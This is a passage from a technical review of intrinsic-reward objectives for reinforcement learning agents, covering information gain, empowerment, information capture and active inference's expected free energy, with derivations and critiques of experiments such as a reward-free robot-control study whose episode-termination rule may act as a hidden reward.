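The comparison between the maximum-occupancy and active inference agents depends on the penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to 100, although the preferences they had given the active inference agent implied a penalty of about 1,382. With the higher penalty, that agent lived much longer but used less of the grid. The maximum-occupancy agent did not need such a penalty, but it sought food because of the designers' rule that an agent without energy cannot move.

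### Variety without evidence

An agent can behave in many different ways and still learn little about how its world works. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare policies by the evidence they collect. One policy is strictly better than another if, given enough time, someone could use its record to simulate what the other would have recorded to any desired accuracy, but not vice versa.

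Their main example is a machine whose alarm may go off once, at a time the agent does not know, or may never go off. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display switched off. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases.

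Inspection is strictly better. Someone who knows the display's rule can simulate its output without seeing it, but a finite period of silence cannot show whether the alarm will ring later. But an agent that maximises empowerment chooses to play, because the buttons let it control the digits. An agent rewarded for surprising observations also plays, because it can never predict the colours. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations plays too if it is scored over at least 64 steps.

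In separate small examples where the agent sees the state but does not know all the rules, every policy that maximises state entropy moves to an uninformative random state and stays there. The best maximum-occupancy policy takes the action that reveals the unknown rule only a third of the time.

An agent that maximises information gain about the rules will inspect the alarm if later gains count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, every policy eventually gains the same 2 bits on average, so the objective cannot rank them. Viteri and colleagues proved that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some initial probability, total information gain always favours a strictly better policy, so this tie cannot occur. Their results concern perfect optimisation in examples built to expose differences, so they do not show how often trained agents make such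 mistakes.

### Making the world predictable

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, turn state-entropy maximisation around. Their method, information capture, aims to minimise the entropy of the states the agent visits, as represented in its learned world model. If $\bar b$ is the agent's average belief over an episode of $T$ steps, then

$$H(\bar b)=\frac1T\sum_t H(b_t)+\frac1T\sum_t D_{KL}[b_t\,\|\,\bar b].$$

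The average entropy is low when the agent is sure of the state at each moment, and the average divergence is low when its beliefs stay the same. The agent therefore has reason to find out what is happening and then to stop it from changing. In one of their illustrations, an agent loses sight of a goat, becomes unsure where it is, finds it and builds a fence around it.

The world model is important because an agent that only tries to make its observations predictable can succeed by staying in an empty room. An agent with a good world model remains uncertain about the moving things outside, so staying in the room does not achieve its objective.

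In practice, Rhinehart and colleagues reward the agent with $-D_{KL}[b_t\,\|\,\bar b]$, where $\bar b$ is the average belief so far. They leave out the entropy of the current belief to encourage exploration, so in principle an agent that stayed equally ignorant throughout would get a perfect score. They also tested niche creation, a reward that includes the entropy and is closer to the stated aim.

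Their TwoRoom environment has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent sees only the area around it and can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. The small version has 25 cells and two particles, and the large one has 225 cells and five particles. In two 3D environments, the agent can trap a bouncing box or shoot approaching monsters. The oracle in the table sees the hidden state and achieves roughly the best possible control. Each figure averages 150 test episodes, 50 from each of three training runs.

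| Agent | Particles stopped, small | Particles in view, small | Particles stopped, large | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information capture | 95% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 94% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Low belief entropy | 6% | 1% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain about the state | 0% | 55% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
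| Predictable observations | 25% | 27% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 46% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 91% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The monster game comes closest to meeting the standard for replacing a reward. None of the reward-free agents saw the game's score during training, yet the information-capture agent killed as many monsters as an oracle trained on that score. But the researchers chose environments where success meant finding moving things and stopping them, which is what the objective favours. The results also depended on the choice of objective. Adding information gain to niche creation more than doubled the time the box spent captured, but reduced the number of monsters killed from 10 to none.

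### Opposite behaviour in the same room

In the small TwoRoom environment, the information-gain agent watched the particles but did not stop any, whereas an agent that acted at random stopped some. A particle produces new information only while it moves, so the information-gain agent has the same incentive as the tiger agent that keeps opening doors. The entropy of the particles' positions was 1.95 for the information-gain agent and 0.22 for the information-capture agent.

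Rhinehart and colleagues did not test state-entropy maximisation there, but its definition implies a direct conflict. If the state includes the particles' positions, the agent should leave them moving, since a stopped particle occupies one cell for the rest of the episode. If the state includes only the agent's own position, the agent should visit both rooms and ignore the particles. The designer's choice of what counts as a state therefore influences the behaviour.

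A maximum-occupancy agent that values only varied actions would choose its actions uniformly at random in TwoRoom, because nothing there can kill it or take away its actions, so every situation has the same value. It would behave identically to the random agent in the table, which stopped 61% of the particles by chance.

An agent trained to make its world predictable still has to explore, because it can't control things that are missing from its world model. Without enough exploration, an agent in an empty room might never learn that there are particles elsewhere, and staying in the room would then seem perfectly predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues separated the two goals by training two policies. One collected data for the world model by seeking information about the model's parameters, while the other used the model to bring the environment under control.

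## How does active inference combine preferences and information?

Active inference uses one score, expected free energy (EFE), for both exploring and pursuing a goal. The agent plans by minimising EFE, which is low for plans likely to bring preferred observations or information.

### Deriving expected free energy

An active inference agent perceives by minimising a related quantity, variational free energy. Let $p(o,s)$ be the probability that its world model gives to a state and an observation together, and let $q(s\mid o)$ be its approximate belief after the observation. Then

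$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid o)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o)-\ln p(o,s)\big]=D_{KL}\big[q(s\mid o)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]-\ln p(o).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the belief agrees with Bayes' rule, so minimising $F$ brings the agent's belief close to the correct belief state. The last term measures how surprising the observation is, and perception cannot change it because the observation has already arrived.

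When the agent plans, the observation is still to come. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the usual derivation. For each plan $\pi$, the agent uses its world model to predict states and observations. Its goals enter through a second, biased model $\tilde p(o,s)$, in which the wanted observations are likely. The EFE of one future step is

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

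The next step is to split the biased model into the preference prior and the belief that the agent would hold after each observation, $\tilde p(o,s)=\tilde p(o)\,q(s\mid o,\pi)$. The agent's wishes then affect which observations it seeks but not what it concludes from them. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln\tilde p(o)+\ln q(s\mid\pi)-\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)\big].$$

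The last two terms compare the agent's prediction with its later belief. On average they equal minus the information gain, so

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log-preference}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

This covers information about states. *Scaling active inference* (2019) adds a term for information about parameters when the agent is also unsure of the rules.

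*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent form. Information gain is the entropy of the observation minus its average entropy when the state is known, so

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk measures how much the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how noisy the agent's observations would be in the states it expects to visit.

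### A preferred step or an informative one

Suppose a robot thinks its charger is equally likely to be in the left room or the right room. It can either step into sunlight, which it prefers but which reveals nothing about the charger, or step up to a sign that correctly reads "left" or "right". In the preference prior, its designer has made the two readings equally probable and sunlight $w$ times as probable as either.

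The preferred probability is then $w/(w+2)$ for sunlight and $1/(w+2)$ for each reading. The sign distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities, so it provides $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats of information.

| $w$ | EFE of sunlight (nats) | EFE of the sign (nats) | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 | Sign |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.56 | Sign |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.92 | Sunlight |

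The choice flips at $w=2$, where the log-preference for sunlight exceeds that for a reading by 0.69 nats. If the sign were right only 85% of the time, like the tiger agent's hearing, it would provide 0.27 nats of information and the choice would flip at $w=1.31$.

Many active inference agents choose each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$ instead of always taking the best one. The robot's choice then shifts gradually as $w$ increases. It steps into sunlight 43% of the time at $w=1.5$, 50% at $w=2$ and 60% at $w=3$. In this example, these figures equal the preferred probability of sunlight, so the robot's behaviour matches its preference prior.

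### Preferences as rewards

The conversion between rewards and preferences described earlier is $\ln\tilde p(o)=r(o)-\ln Z$, where $r$ is the reward and the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant doesn't affect the agent's choice between plans of equal length, so the first part of the EFE is in effect an expected reward. At $w=2$, observing sunlight gives 0.69 more reward than reading the sign.

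This conversion makes one unit of reward worth one nat of information. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can change the plan in active inference. At $w=1.5$ the advantage of sunlight is 0.41, and the robot reads the sign. With rewards ten times as large, the advantage is 4.1, and the robot steps into sunlight. A supervisor who writes a preference prior therefore also sets how much information is worth relative to reward, perhaps without meaning to.

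*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) points out that a designer can also keep a numerical reward and treat it as part of the observation. The preference prior then assigns high probability to high rewards, so the agent still needs a supervisor to supply the reward.

An agent without preferences can mean two different things. If the preference prior is flat, every observation is equally welcome and the EFE reduces to minus the information gain plus a constant. This agent acts on information alone. But a designer could also leave out the biased model and use the agent's own predictions in its place. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that the score is then

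$$G(\pi)=-IG(\pi)+H(o\mid\pi),$$

where $IG$ is the information gain. The same work notes that this agent maximises information gain if its plan fully determines what it will observe. In that case, however, there is nothing to learn and both terms are zero. In general their sum is just the ambiguity. For the robot's sign, a gain of 0.69 nats cancels an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the robot has no reason to read it. The agent seeks information only if something in its score stops this cancellation, and a flat preference prior does so.

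### Does the information term follow from the theory?

Most intrinsic rewards are presented as additions to a designer's objective. Supporters of active inference make a stronger claim for the EFE, which *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls "a fairly universal objective function". The usual argument starts from the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimising free energy. On this view, an agent that does this must, to be consistent, expect its future actions to minimise free energy too, and its curiosity results from the same process that keeps it alive.

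Millidge and colleagues checked whether the EFE really is free energy extended into the future. They kept the formula for variational free energy and averaged it over predicted observations:

$$G_{\text{future}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\big].$$

The extended free energy uses the agent's later belief where the expected free energy (EFE) uses the agent's prediction. The two scores differ by exactly the information gain, so subtracting information gain from the extended free energy gives the EFE. The paper concludes that the information term is in the EFE "by construction".

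They go further and argue that the extended free energy discourages exploration. They split the biased model into a preferred observation for each state and a prediction of the state, which leaves a penalty on information gain. The penalty depends on this split. With the split used to derive the EFE, the beliefs cancel and only the expected log-preference remains, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes information gain. The robot would then ignore the value of the sign and step into sunlight whenever $w$ exceeded 1.

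As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose minimising the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. This objective has a clear meaning and includes the same information gain as the EFE, plus an incentive to visit states with uncertain readings, which they count as a second kind of exploration. But under the split used for the EFE, the objective equals the risk without the ambiguity. If the preference prior is flat, minimising risk means maximising the entropy of observations. A robot with that aim would walk into the foggy cell from the previous section, where its readings are random and it learns nothing.

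Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep the original free energy and change the model instead. They add "epistemic priors", which make plans more probable if they lead to varied states, states more probable if they give clear readings, and observations more probable if they reveal the rules. For plans $u$, minimising the free energy of the enlarged model then means minimising

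$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q(u)}\big[G(u)\big]+\text{complexity}+\text{constant}.$$

Complexity is the cost of moving the agent's beliefs away from what its world model predicts.

There is a proof that an agent can plan with the expected free energy (EFE) using the same kind of inference it uses to perceive. The proof moves the information terms from the objective into the model by adding epistemic priors chosen to produce those terms, so it doesn't settle where curiosity comes from. Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed before inference begins, epistemic priors depend on beliefs the agent is still computing.

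Their version also defines preferences over hidden states instead of observations, which changes the effect of flat preferences. Suppose a move throws the robot at random into one of four cells that all give the same reading. The reading doesn't tell the robot where it landed, so the information gain is zero. But with flat preferences over states, the move scores $\ln 4\approx1.39$ nats better than staying in one known cell, because the predicted state is spread over four cells instead of one. This resembles state-entropy maximisation more than information-seeking.

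A follow-up, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, shows exactly what the epistemic priors add. For states $x_t$, observations $y_t$, actions $u_t$ and unknown rules $\theta$, the addition to ordinary free energy is

$$\sum_t\Big(2H(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)-H(x_t\mid x_{t-1},u_t)-H(y_t\mid x_t)\Big).$$

One copy of $H(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)$ penalises ambiguity. The other copy, together with $-H(y_t\mid x_t)$, rewards information about the rules. The remaining term rewards varied outcomes. Without these added terms, the method is ordinary inference with a preference prior, and according to the paper, only the choice of these terms is specific to active inference. In the paper's three grid worlds, the full objective did better than versions with parts removed. This is evidence that the information terms are useful, but it does not show that they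 follow from the free energy principle.

The algebra therefore suggests that the information term is a design choice. If so, its usual weight of one is also a convention, and a designer can change it without violating a law of behaviour.

### Plans and policies

The standard EFE scores plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. Papers on active inference often call such a sequence a "policy", but in reinforcement learning a policy can choose each action based on what the agent has just seen. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) illustrates the difference with a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The agent can see which passage is open only after it enters.

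Suppose getting through earns 1, getting stuck earns 0, and a long safe route earns 0.7. The plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each have an expected reward of 0.5, so a planner that maximizes only expected reward over such plans takes the long route, even though the policy "enter, then take the open passage" earns 1.

An information term can hide the planner's inability to change course later, but only while the rewards are small. Seeing which passage is open provides 0.69 nats, which raises the score of each short plan to 1.19. The agent enters, sees the obstacle, makes a new plan and gets through. If all the rewards are ten times as large, the short plans score 5.69 and the long route scores 7, so the agent takes the long route and misses a reward of 10.

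Nuijten and de Vries tested the two components separately in a maze with five locations in a ring. The goal is at one of two locations. A cue shows which one, but the agent then restarts from a random location. At the riskiest setting, ending at the goal earns 1, ending at any other location earns −1, and taking a safe exit earns 0.33. If the agent decides in advance which move to make after the cue, it is equally likely to end at each of the five locations, so its expected reward is −0.6. An agent that waits to see where it has landed before choosing a move can always reach the goal.

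Agents without an information term did not seek the cue, and agents whose later actions could not depend on later states could not use it reliably. The two agents that solved the maze had an information term and could make later actions depend on later states. One was Sophisticated Inference, an earlier method that searches a tree of possible observations and chooses an action at each branch. The other directly represented how actions depend on states, without a tree.

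Fixed plans also become too numerous to score. With four possible actions and ten steps there are 1,048,576 of them, and with continuous actions there are infinitely many. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis therefore extend the EFE from plans to policies on beliefs, $\pi(a\mid b)$, which give a probability for each action in each belief state. The EFE of a policy from belief $b_t$ is

$$G^{\pi}(b_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau-t}\left(\ln\pi(a_\tau\mid b_\tau)-r_\tau-\ln\frac{q(s_{\tau+1}\mid o_{\tau+1},b_\tau)}{P(s_{\tau+1}\mid b_\tau,a_\tau)}\right)\right].$$

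The first term appears because the agent's future actions are now uncertain, and it favours policies that vary those actions. The last term is the information gain. The discount factor, borrowed from reinforcement learning, keeps the infinite sum finite.

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis replace the log-preference with the reward $r_\tau$. They set the log-probability of the next observation, given the belief and action, equal to the expected reward for that belief and action. This can't be literally true of a probability distribution. The reward doesn't depend on which observation arrives, so the distribution would have to be flat, and the set of possible observations alone determines the height of a flat distribution. The step is better understood as replacing one score with another. It lets the supervisor reward states and actions directly, but the agent no longer has a single distribution of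 observations to aim for.

### Three weights

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis then give each part of the score its own weight. At each step the agent receives the combined reward

$$r_t^{\text{total}}=\alpha\,r_t+\zeta\ln\frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1},b_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t)}-\beta\ln\pi(a_t\mid b_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ weights extrinsic reward, $\zeta$ weights information about the hidden state, and $\beta$ weights policy entropy, which measures how varied the agent's actions are in a given belief state.

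| Agent | $\alpha$ | $\zeta$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-free | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The information term is the version of information gain that leads the tiger agent to keep opening doors.

Adding even a small $\alpha$ can change behaviour substantially. When its hearing is 85% reliable, the reward-free tiger agent opens doors at the best time for the task but has no preference between them. Any positive $\alpha$ makes it prefer the safe door. At 65% reliability, the best time to open a door differs between the two aims, and the behaviour depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\zeta$.

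The weight $\beta$ complicates the reward-free case. If $G^*(b,a)$ is the lowest EFE the agent can achieve after taking action $a$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid b)\propto\exp\big(-G^*(b,a)/\beta\big).$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as $\beta$ grows, its actions become uniformly random. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis build their main algorithm on soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards policy entropy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\zeta=0$, this algorithm is the method Han and colleagues used for the walking robot. For the reward-free version, Malekzadeh and Plataniotis set $\alpha$ to zero but keep $\beta$ above zero. That agent earns an intrinsic reward for varied actions as well as for information, so good performance would not show that information alone was responsible.

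### When the agent can plan one step at a time

To avoid searching over whole futures, Malekzadeh and Plataniotis use a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation as the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows:

$$V^{\pi}(b_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t^{\text{total}}+\gamma V^{\pi}(b_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $V^\pi=-G^\pi$. Such an equation works only if the situation includes everything that affects the next reward and the next situation.

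When the reward is information, it can be defined on the agent's belief state but not on the hidden state alone. Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent that has heard nothing expects to gain 0.39 bits by listening, while an agent that has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other expects to gain only 0.05 bits. The rewards differ even though the hidden state and the action are the same. The belief state determines the expected information gain of every action, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation.

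The combined reward is in effect a case of the ρPOMDP of Araya-López and colleagues, which allows any reward that depends on belief and action. They show that a planner can approximate the value with planes if the reward is convex in the belief, as negative entropy is. That guarantee doesn't cover the combined reward, because the information gain from a single observation is concave in the belief, peaking when the agent is unsure and falling to zero when it is certain. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis approximate the value with a neural network, which does not need convexity.

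Working with beliefs also prevents the agent from counting the same information twice. The derivation that Millidge and colleagues describe treats future steps as independent, so it compares each observation with the agent's current predictions. It would score two listens as 0.78 bits, but the true total is 0.60 because the second listen adds less information than the first. It would score ten listens as 3.9 bits, although there is only one bit to learn about the tiger's position. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* avoids this error by scoring all future observations together, while the Bellman equation does so by updating the belief after each observation.

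If the agent also seeks parameter information, its belief has to cover the unknown rules as well as the state. Otherwise two agents could hold the same belief about the tiger but have different amounts left to learn about their hearing. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis reward only state information, so they don't need this larger belief. But their agent has to learn its world model, and as the model changes, the information reward for an action can rise or fall even if the environment stays the same.

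For a fixed model, they proved that the Bellman equation has a unique solution and that repeatedly updating the values and the policy leads to the best policy in the class they allow. The proof assumes continuous functions and bounded sets of states, actions, observations and rewards. It also assumes that the agent has the exact belief, but in practice the agent has a list of numbers that a neural network updates after each observation, and two different beliefs may produce nearly the same list.

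An exact measurement of a continuous quantity would provide infinite information if the agent had been at all unsure of its value. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis keep the measured gain finite by representing predictions and updated beliefs as bell curves whose widths a neural network learns. The intrinsic reward for reading a speed sensor therefore depends partly on how much precision the network has learned to assign to its estimates.

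## Has an agent with no reward solved continuous control tasks?

The claim that information-seeking makes reward design optional comes from the first version of Malekzadeh and Plataniotis's paper, from December 2022. They trained simulated robots without extrinsic reward and recorded how long each attempt lasted. But a robot can last a long time without doing its task, and ending each attempt when the robot fell gave the agent an incentive to stay upright. Later versions of the paper dropped this experiment.

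### The 2022 experiment

The three tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot and HalfCheetah is a two-legged one, and both must move forward. InvertedDoublePendulum is a cart that must balance two poles joined end to end. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis hid part of the state by replacing some sensor readings with zeros. Hopper lost five of its 11 readings, InvertedDoublePendulum lost four of 11, and HalfCheetah lost three of 17. They chose readings whose loss had clearly hurt performance in preliminary tests.

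The researchers first trained the world model on data from randomly chosen actions, then trained the policy. The reward-free agent, which received only the information reward and the bonus for varied actions, trained for 100 episodes. Each episode ended when the robot failed or after 10,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs with different random starting points.

They measured only episode length, explaining that they could not measure total extrinsic reward because they had removed it from the agent's objective. But a simulator can still calculate a reward that the agent never receives. Rhinehart and colleagues, for example, recorded the monster game's score for agents that did not see it.

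Malekzadeh and Plataniotis reported that the agent's behaviour converged when it was trained only to seek information, whereas an agent trained only on extrinsic reward failed early in its episodes. They attributed the difference to sparse rewards. In the hopper task, as they describe it, the robot earns a reward of 1 only after moving more than two units forward.

The two agents differed in more than their rewards, though. The agent with only extrinsic reward was a standard soft actor-critic, which acts on raw observations, while the reward-free agent acted on a state inferred by its world model. The method of Han and colleagues would have been a closer match, because it infers the state but pursues only extrinsic reward. It was part of the paper's main comparison, where every agent received the reward:

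| Partially observed task | Standard soft actor-critic | Han and colleagues' method | With information term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,700 | 3,290 | 3,972 |
| Hopper | 783 | 1,722 | 2,201 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 2,213 | 5,777 | 6,747 |

On all three tasks, the values change more from the first column to the second than from the second to the third. Inferring the hidden state may therefore also explain much of the difference in episode length.

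With the information term, the hopper scored 2,201 when five readings were missing but only 1,958 when it had all of them. Missing readings cannot make the task easier, so the scores must also reflect how well training happened to go.

### Why the agent would stay up anyway

Expected information gain is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative when the agent's beliefs are exact. If $g_t$ is the expected gain at step $t$ and the robot falls after $N$ steps, the agent's return is

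$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t g_t,\qquad g_t\ge 0.$$

Another step upright can add to this sum but cannot reduce it. A fall ends the sum.

The incentive depends on the value the agent expects after an episode ends. Standard practice is to set this value to zero, which *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes as less neutral than it looks. Zero is worse than anything the agent could get by continuing if every reward is positive, but better if every reward is negative, in which case the agent has a reason to end the episode.

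Now suppose the agent receives the same positive reward $c$ at every step, whatever it does. Its return is

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma},$$

which grows with $N$. Ending the episode at a fall is equivalent to letting it run forever with a reward of $c$ before the fall and zero afterwards. That is a reward for not having fallen. A supervisor has specified it by deciding what counts as a fall, even if the number $c$ carries no information about the task.

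Information gain can itself be constant. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and each move adds a random error with a variance of 1 to the distance it intended. A sensor then reports its position, also with an error variance of 1. After a few steps, the variance of the robot's belief settles at 1.62 before each reading and 0.62 after it. With bell-shaped errors, each reading provides

$$\frac12\ln\frac{1.62}{0.62}\approx0.48\text{ nats},$$

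no matter where the robot goes. An agent that seeks information about its position would have no preference between moves. But if some moves made it fall and ended the episode, it would avoid them. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would collect 19 nats by falling after 50 steps and 48 nats by staying up for 1,000.

A hopper is more complicated than this robot, and some of its movements will be more informative than others. With the same discount factor, the agent would prefer a 50-step tumble to staying up until the limit only if the tumble provided more than about 2.5 times as much information per step.

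The argument has a gap, because the agent computes its information reward from learned beliefs and not exact ones. Let $P$ be the distribution in its world model and $q$ its learned approximation to the belief after an observation. If the agent averages over outcomes sampled from its world model, the reward it computes is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{q(s'\mid o')}{P(s')}\right]=IG-\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D_{KL}\big[P(s'\mid o')\,\|\,q(s'\mid o')\big]\Big],$$

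where $s'$ and $o'$ are the next state and observation, with the current situation and action left out of the notation. The last term is the error in the learned belief. If the error exceeds the true information gain, the reward is negative and the agent does better by falling early. The bonus for varied actions can also be negative when actions are continuous. The incentive to stay up is therefore what the theory predicts for accurate beliefs, but only a further experiment could show how strong it was in these runs.

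### A known problem in imitation learning

Researchers have seen the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a designed reward. Many imitation learning methods learn a reward function that favours the expert's behaviour. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that the formulas for these rewards had an implicit bias, which helped in some environments and hurt in others.

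*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, isolates the bias in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. The reward for every step is 1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that assigns a positive reward to everything will do well in the first version and badly in the second, without learning to tell them apart. Scores are "spuriously high" when the bias suits the task.

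The maintainers of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, go further and argue that a hand-designed rule for ending episodes gives an algorithm significant information about the reward. They write that in common test tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, an algorithm needs to learn only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". They cite a result in which a well-known imitation method reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. By default, the library blocks its reward-learning methods from running on tasks with variable episode lengths.

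An agent that seeks information has the right sign built in, as long as its beliefs are accurate.

### The missing control and the missing measure

A control agent with a constant positive reward would show how much information-seeking contributed. It would have the same world model, bonus for varied actions and number of episodes, but a fixed number would replace the information gain. If the control balanced for just as long, the results would give no reason to credit information-seeking. If it fell much sooner, the incentive to keep the episode going would not fully explain the original agent's success. Information gain might also have given that agent a more useful signal before it had learned to balance.

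Distance travelled or task return would show whether the hopper did the task or only stayed up, since it can prolong an episode by standing still. The rule that ends an episode when the hopper falls doesn't favour any direction, so if a reward-free hopper had travelled steadily forward, that rule alone could hardly have explained it. Similarly, the maintainers of the imitation library accept variable-length episodes when the rule for ending them is trivial and the behaviour the agent must learn is complex, provided that researchers disclose the rule.

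The pendulum task is to keep the poles up, so episode length is a sensible measure of success. But a constant reward would also encourage longer episodes. The agent might have balanced the poles well and still have relied on the supervisor's definition of failure.

A simpler test is to let the episode continue after a fall. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this change in a hopper experiment on a different question, whether a method of reusing past experience harms agents with several objectives. The harm had a standardised effect of −2.86 when falls ended the episode and −0.51 when they did not, and the interval for the smaller effect included zero. Changing this one rule can therefore substantially change the result of a hopper experiment. A reward-free hopper could still gather information after a fall,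 so the agent would stay up only if standing or hopping gave it more information than lying down.

### A cheetah that cannot fail

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis list HalfCheetah among tasks whose episodes end on failure, but the standard HalfCheetah has no such rule. According to *Half Cheetah*, the task's reference page in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated environments, the task "never terminates" and an episode lasts 1,000 steps by default. An older version of the page, which covers the release used in 2022, also gives the time limit as the only way for an episode to end.

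If the researchers used the standard task and raised the limit to 10,000 steps, every episode would have lasted 10,000 steps, even if the agent lay on its back, so episode length would not measure how well the agent moved. If they added a rule that ended the episode when the agent failed, the cheetah had the same hidden reward as the hopper, and the result depends on a rule they did not describe.

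The standard cheetah reward doesn't fit their explanation of the result either. It combines a reward for moving forward with a penalty for large actions, so it isn't sparse in the way they describe for the hopper.

HalfCheetah would still be a good test of the claim if performance were measured by distance. Nothing the agent does there can shorten the episode, so a constant reward gives it no reason to prefer any behaviour. If a reward-free agent ran, it would have to be running to gain information or to vary its actions. It might run backwards, since neither objective distinguishes between directions.

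### The revised experiments put the reward back

The second version of the paper switched to four tasks in Roboschool, another collection of simulated robots, and added a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker. In one set of tests, the robots sensed only velocities, as in the setting of Han and colleagues described at the start. In the other, they received all the readings with random noise added (standard deviation 0.05).

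Malekzadeh and Plataniotis added the information term to two kinds of agent. G-SAC is a soft actor-critic that infers the hidden state, and its closest comparison is Han and colleagues' method. G-Dreamer extends Dreamer, which trains its policy on sequences generated by its world model. All of these agents received the extrinsic reward, and the return in the table is the total of that reward. Each figure is an average of five runs over the last 200,000 of one million training steps.

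| Task and observations | Han and colleagues | G-SAC | Dreamer | G-Dreamer | Agent that sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, velocities only | 2,938 | 3,859 | 1,926 | 3,413 | 2,994 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 2,170 | 3,655 | 1,294 | 3,226 | 2,994 |
| Hopper, velocities only | 1,781 | 2,468 | 2,043 | 2,766 | 2,434 |
| Hopper, noisy | 1,343 | 2,308 | 1,674 | 2,448 | 2,434 |
| Ant, velocities only | 1,503 | 2,743 | 847 | 2,325 | 3,394 |
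| Ant, noisy | 1,256 | 2,545 | 762 | 1,996 | 3,394 |
| Walker, velocities only | 761 | 1,837 | 821 | 2,173 | 2,225 |
| Walker, noisy | 424 | 1,698 | 578 | 1,956 | 2,225 |

The agents with the information term did better than those without it in all 16 comparisons. On the hopper with velocities only, Dreamer scored 2,043 and G-Dreamer 2,766. The smallest improvement was 31%, for G-SAC on the cheetah with velocities only. On the noisy walker, G-SAC scored four times as much as Han and colleagues' method. A network with memory but no explicit belief state scored from 116 to 1,427, much worse than either agent with the information term.

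The information term also seems to help with noise. With noisy readings, G-SAC scored 92% to 95% of what it scored with velocities only, compared with 56% to 84% for Han and colleagues' method.

These results are good evidence that seeking information can help an agent pursue a given reward. They give a less precise measure of how much of the improvement comes from the information term. The researchers ran the method of Han and colleagues from its original code and modified Dreamer, which was designed for images, to accept sensor readings. G-SAC with the weight on information set to zero would have been a cleaner comparison.

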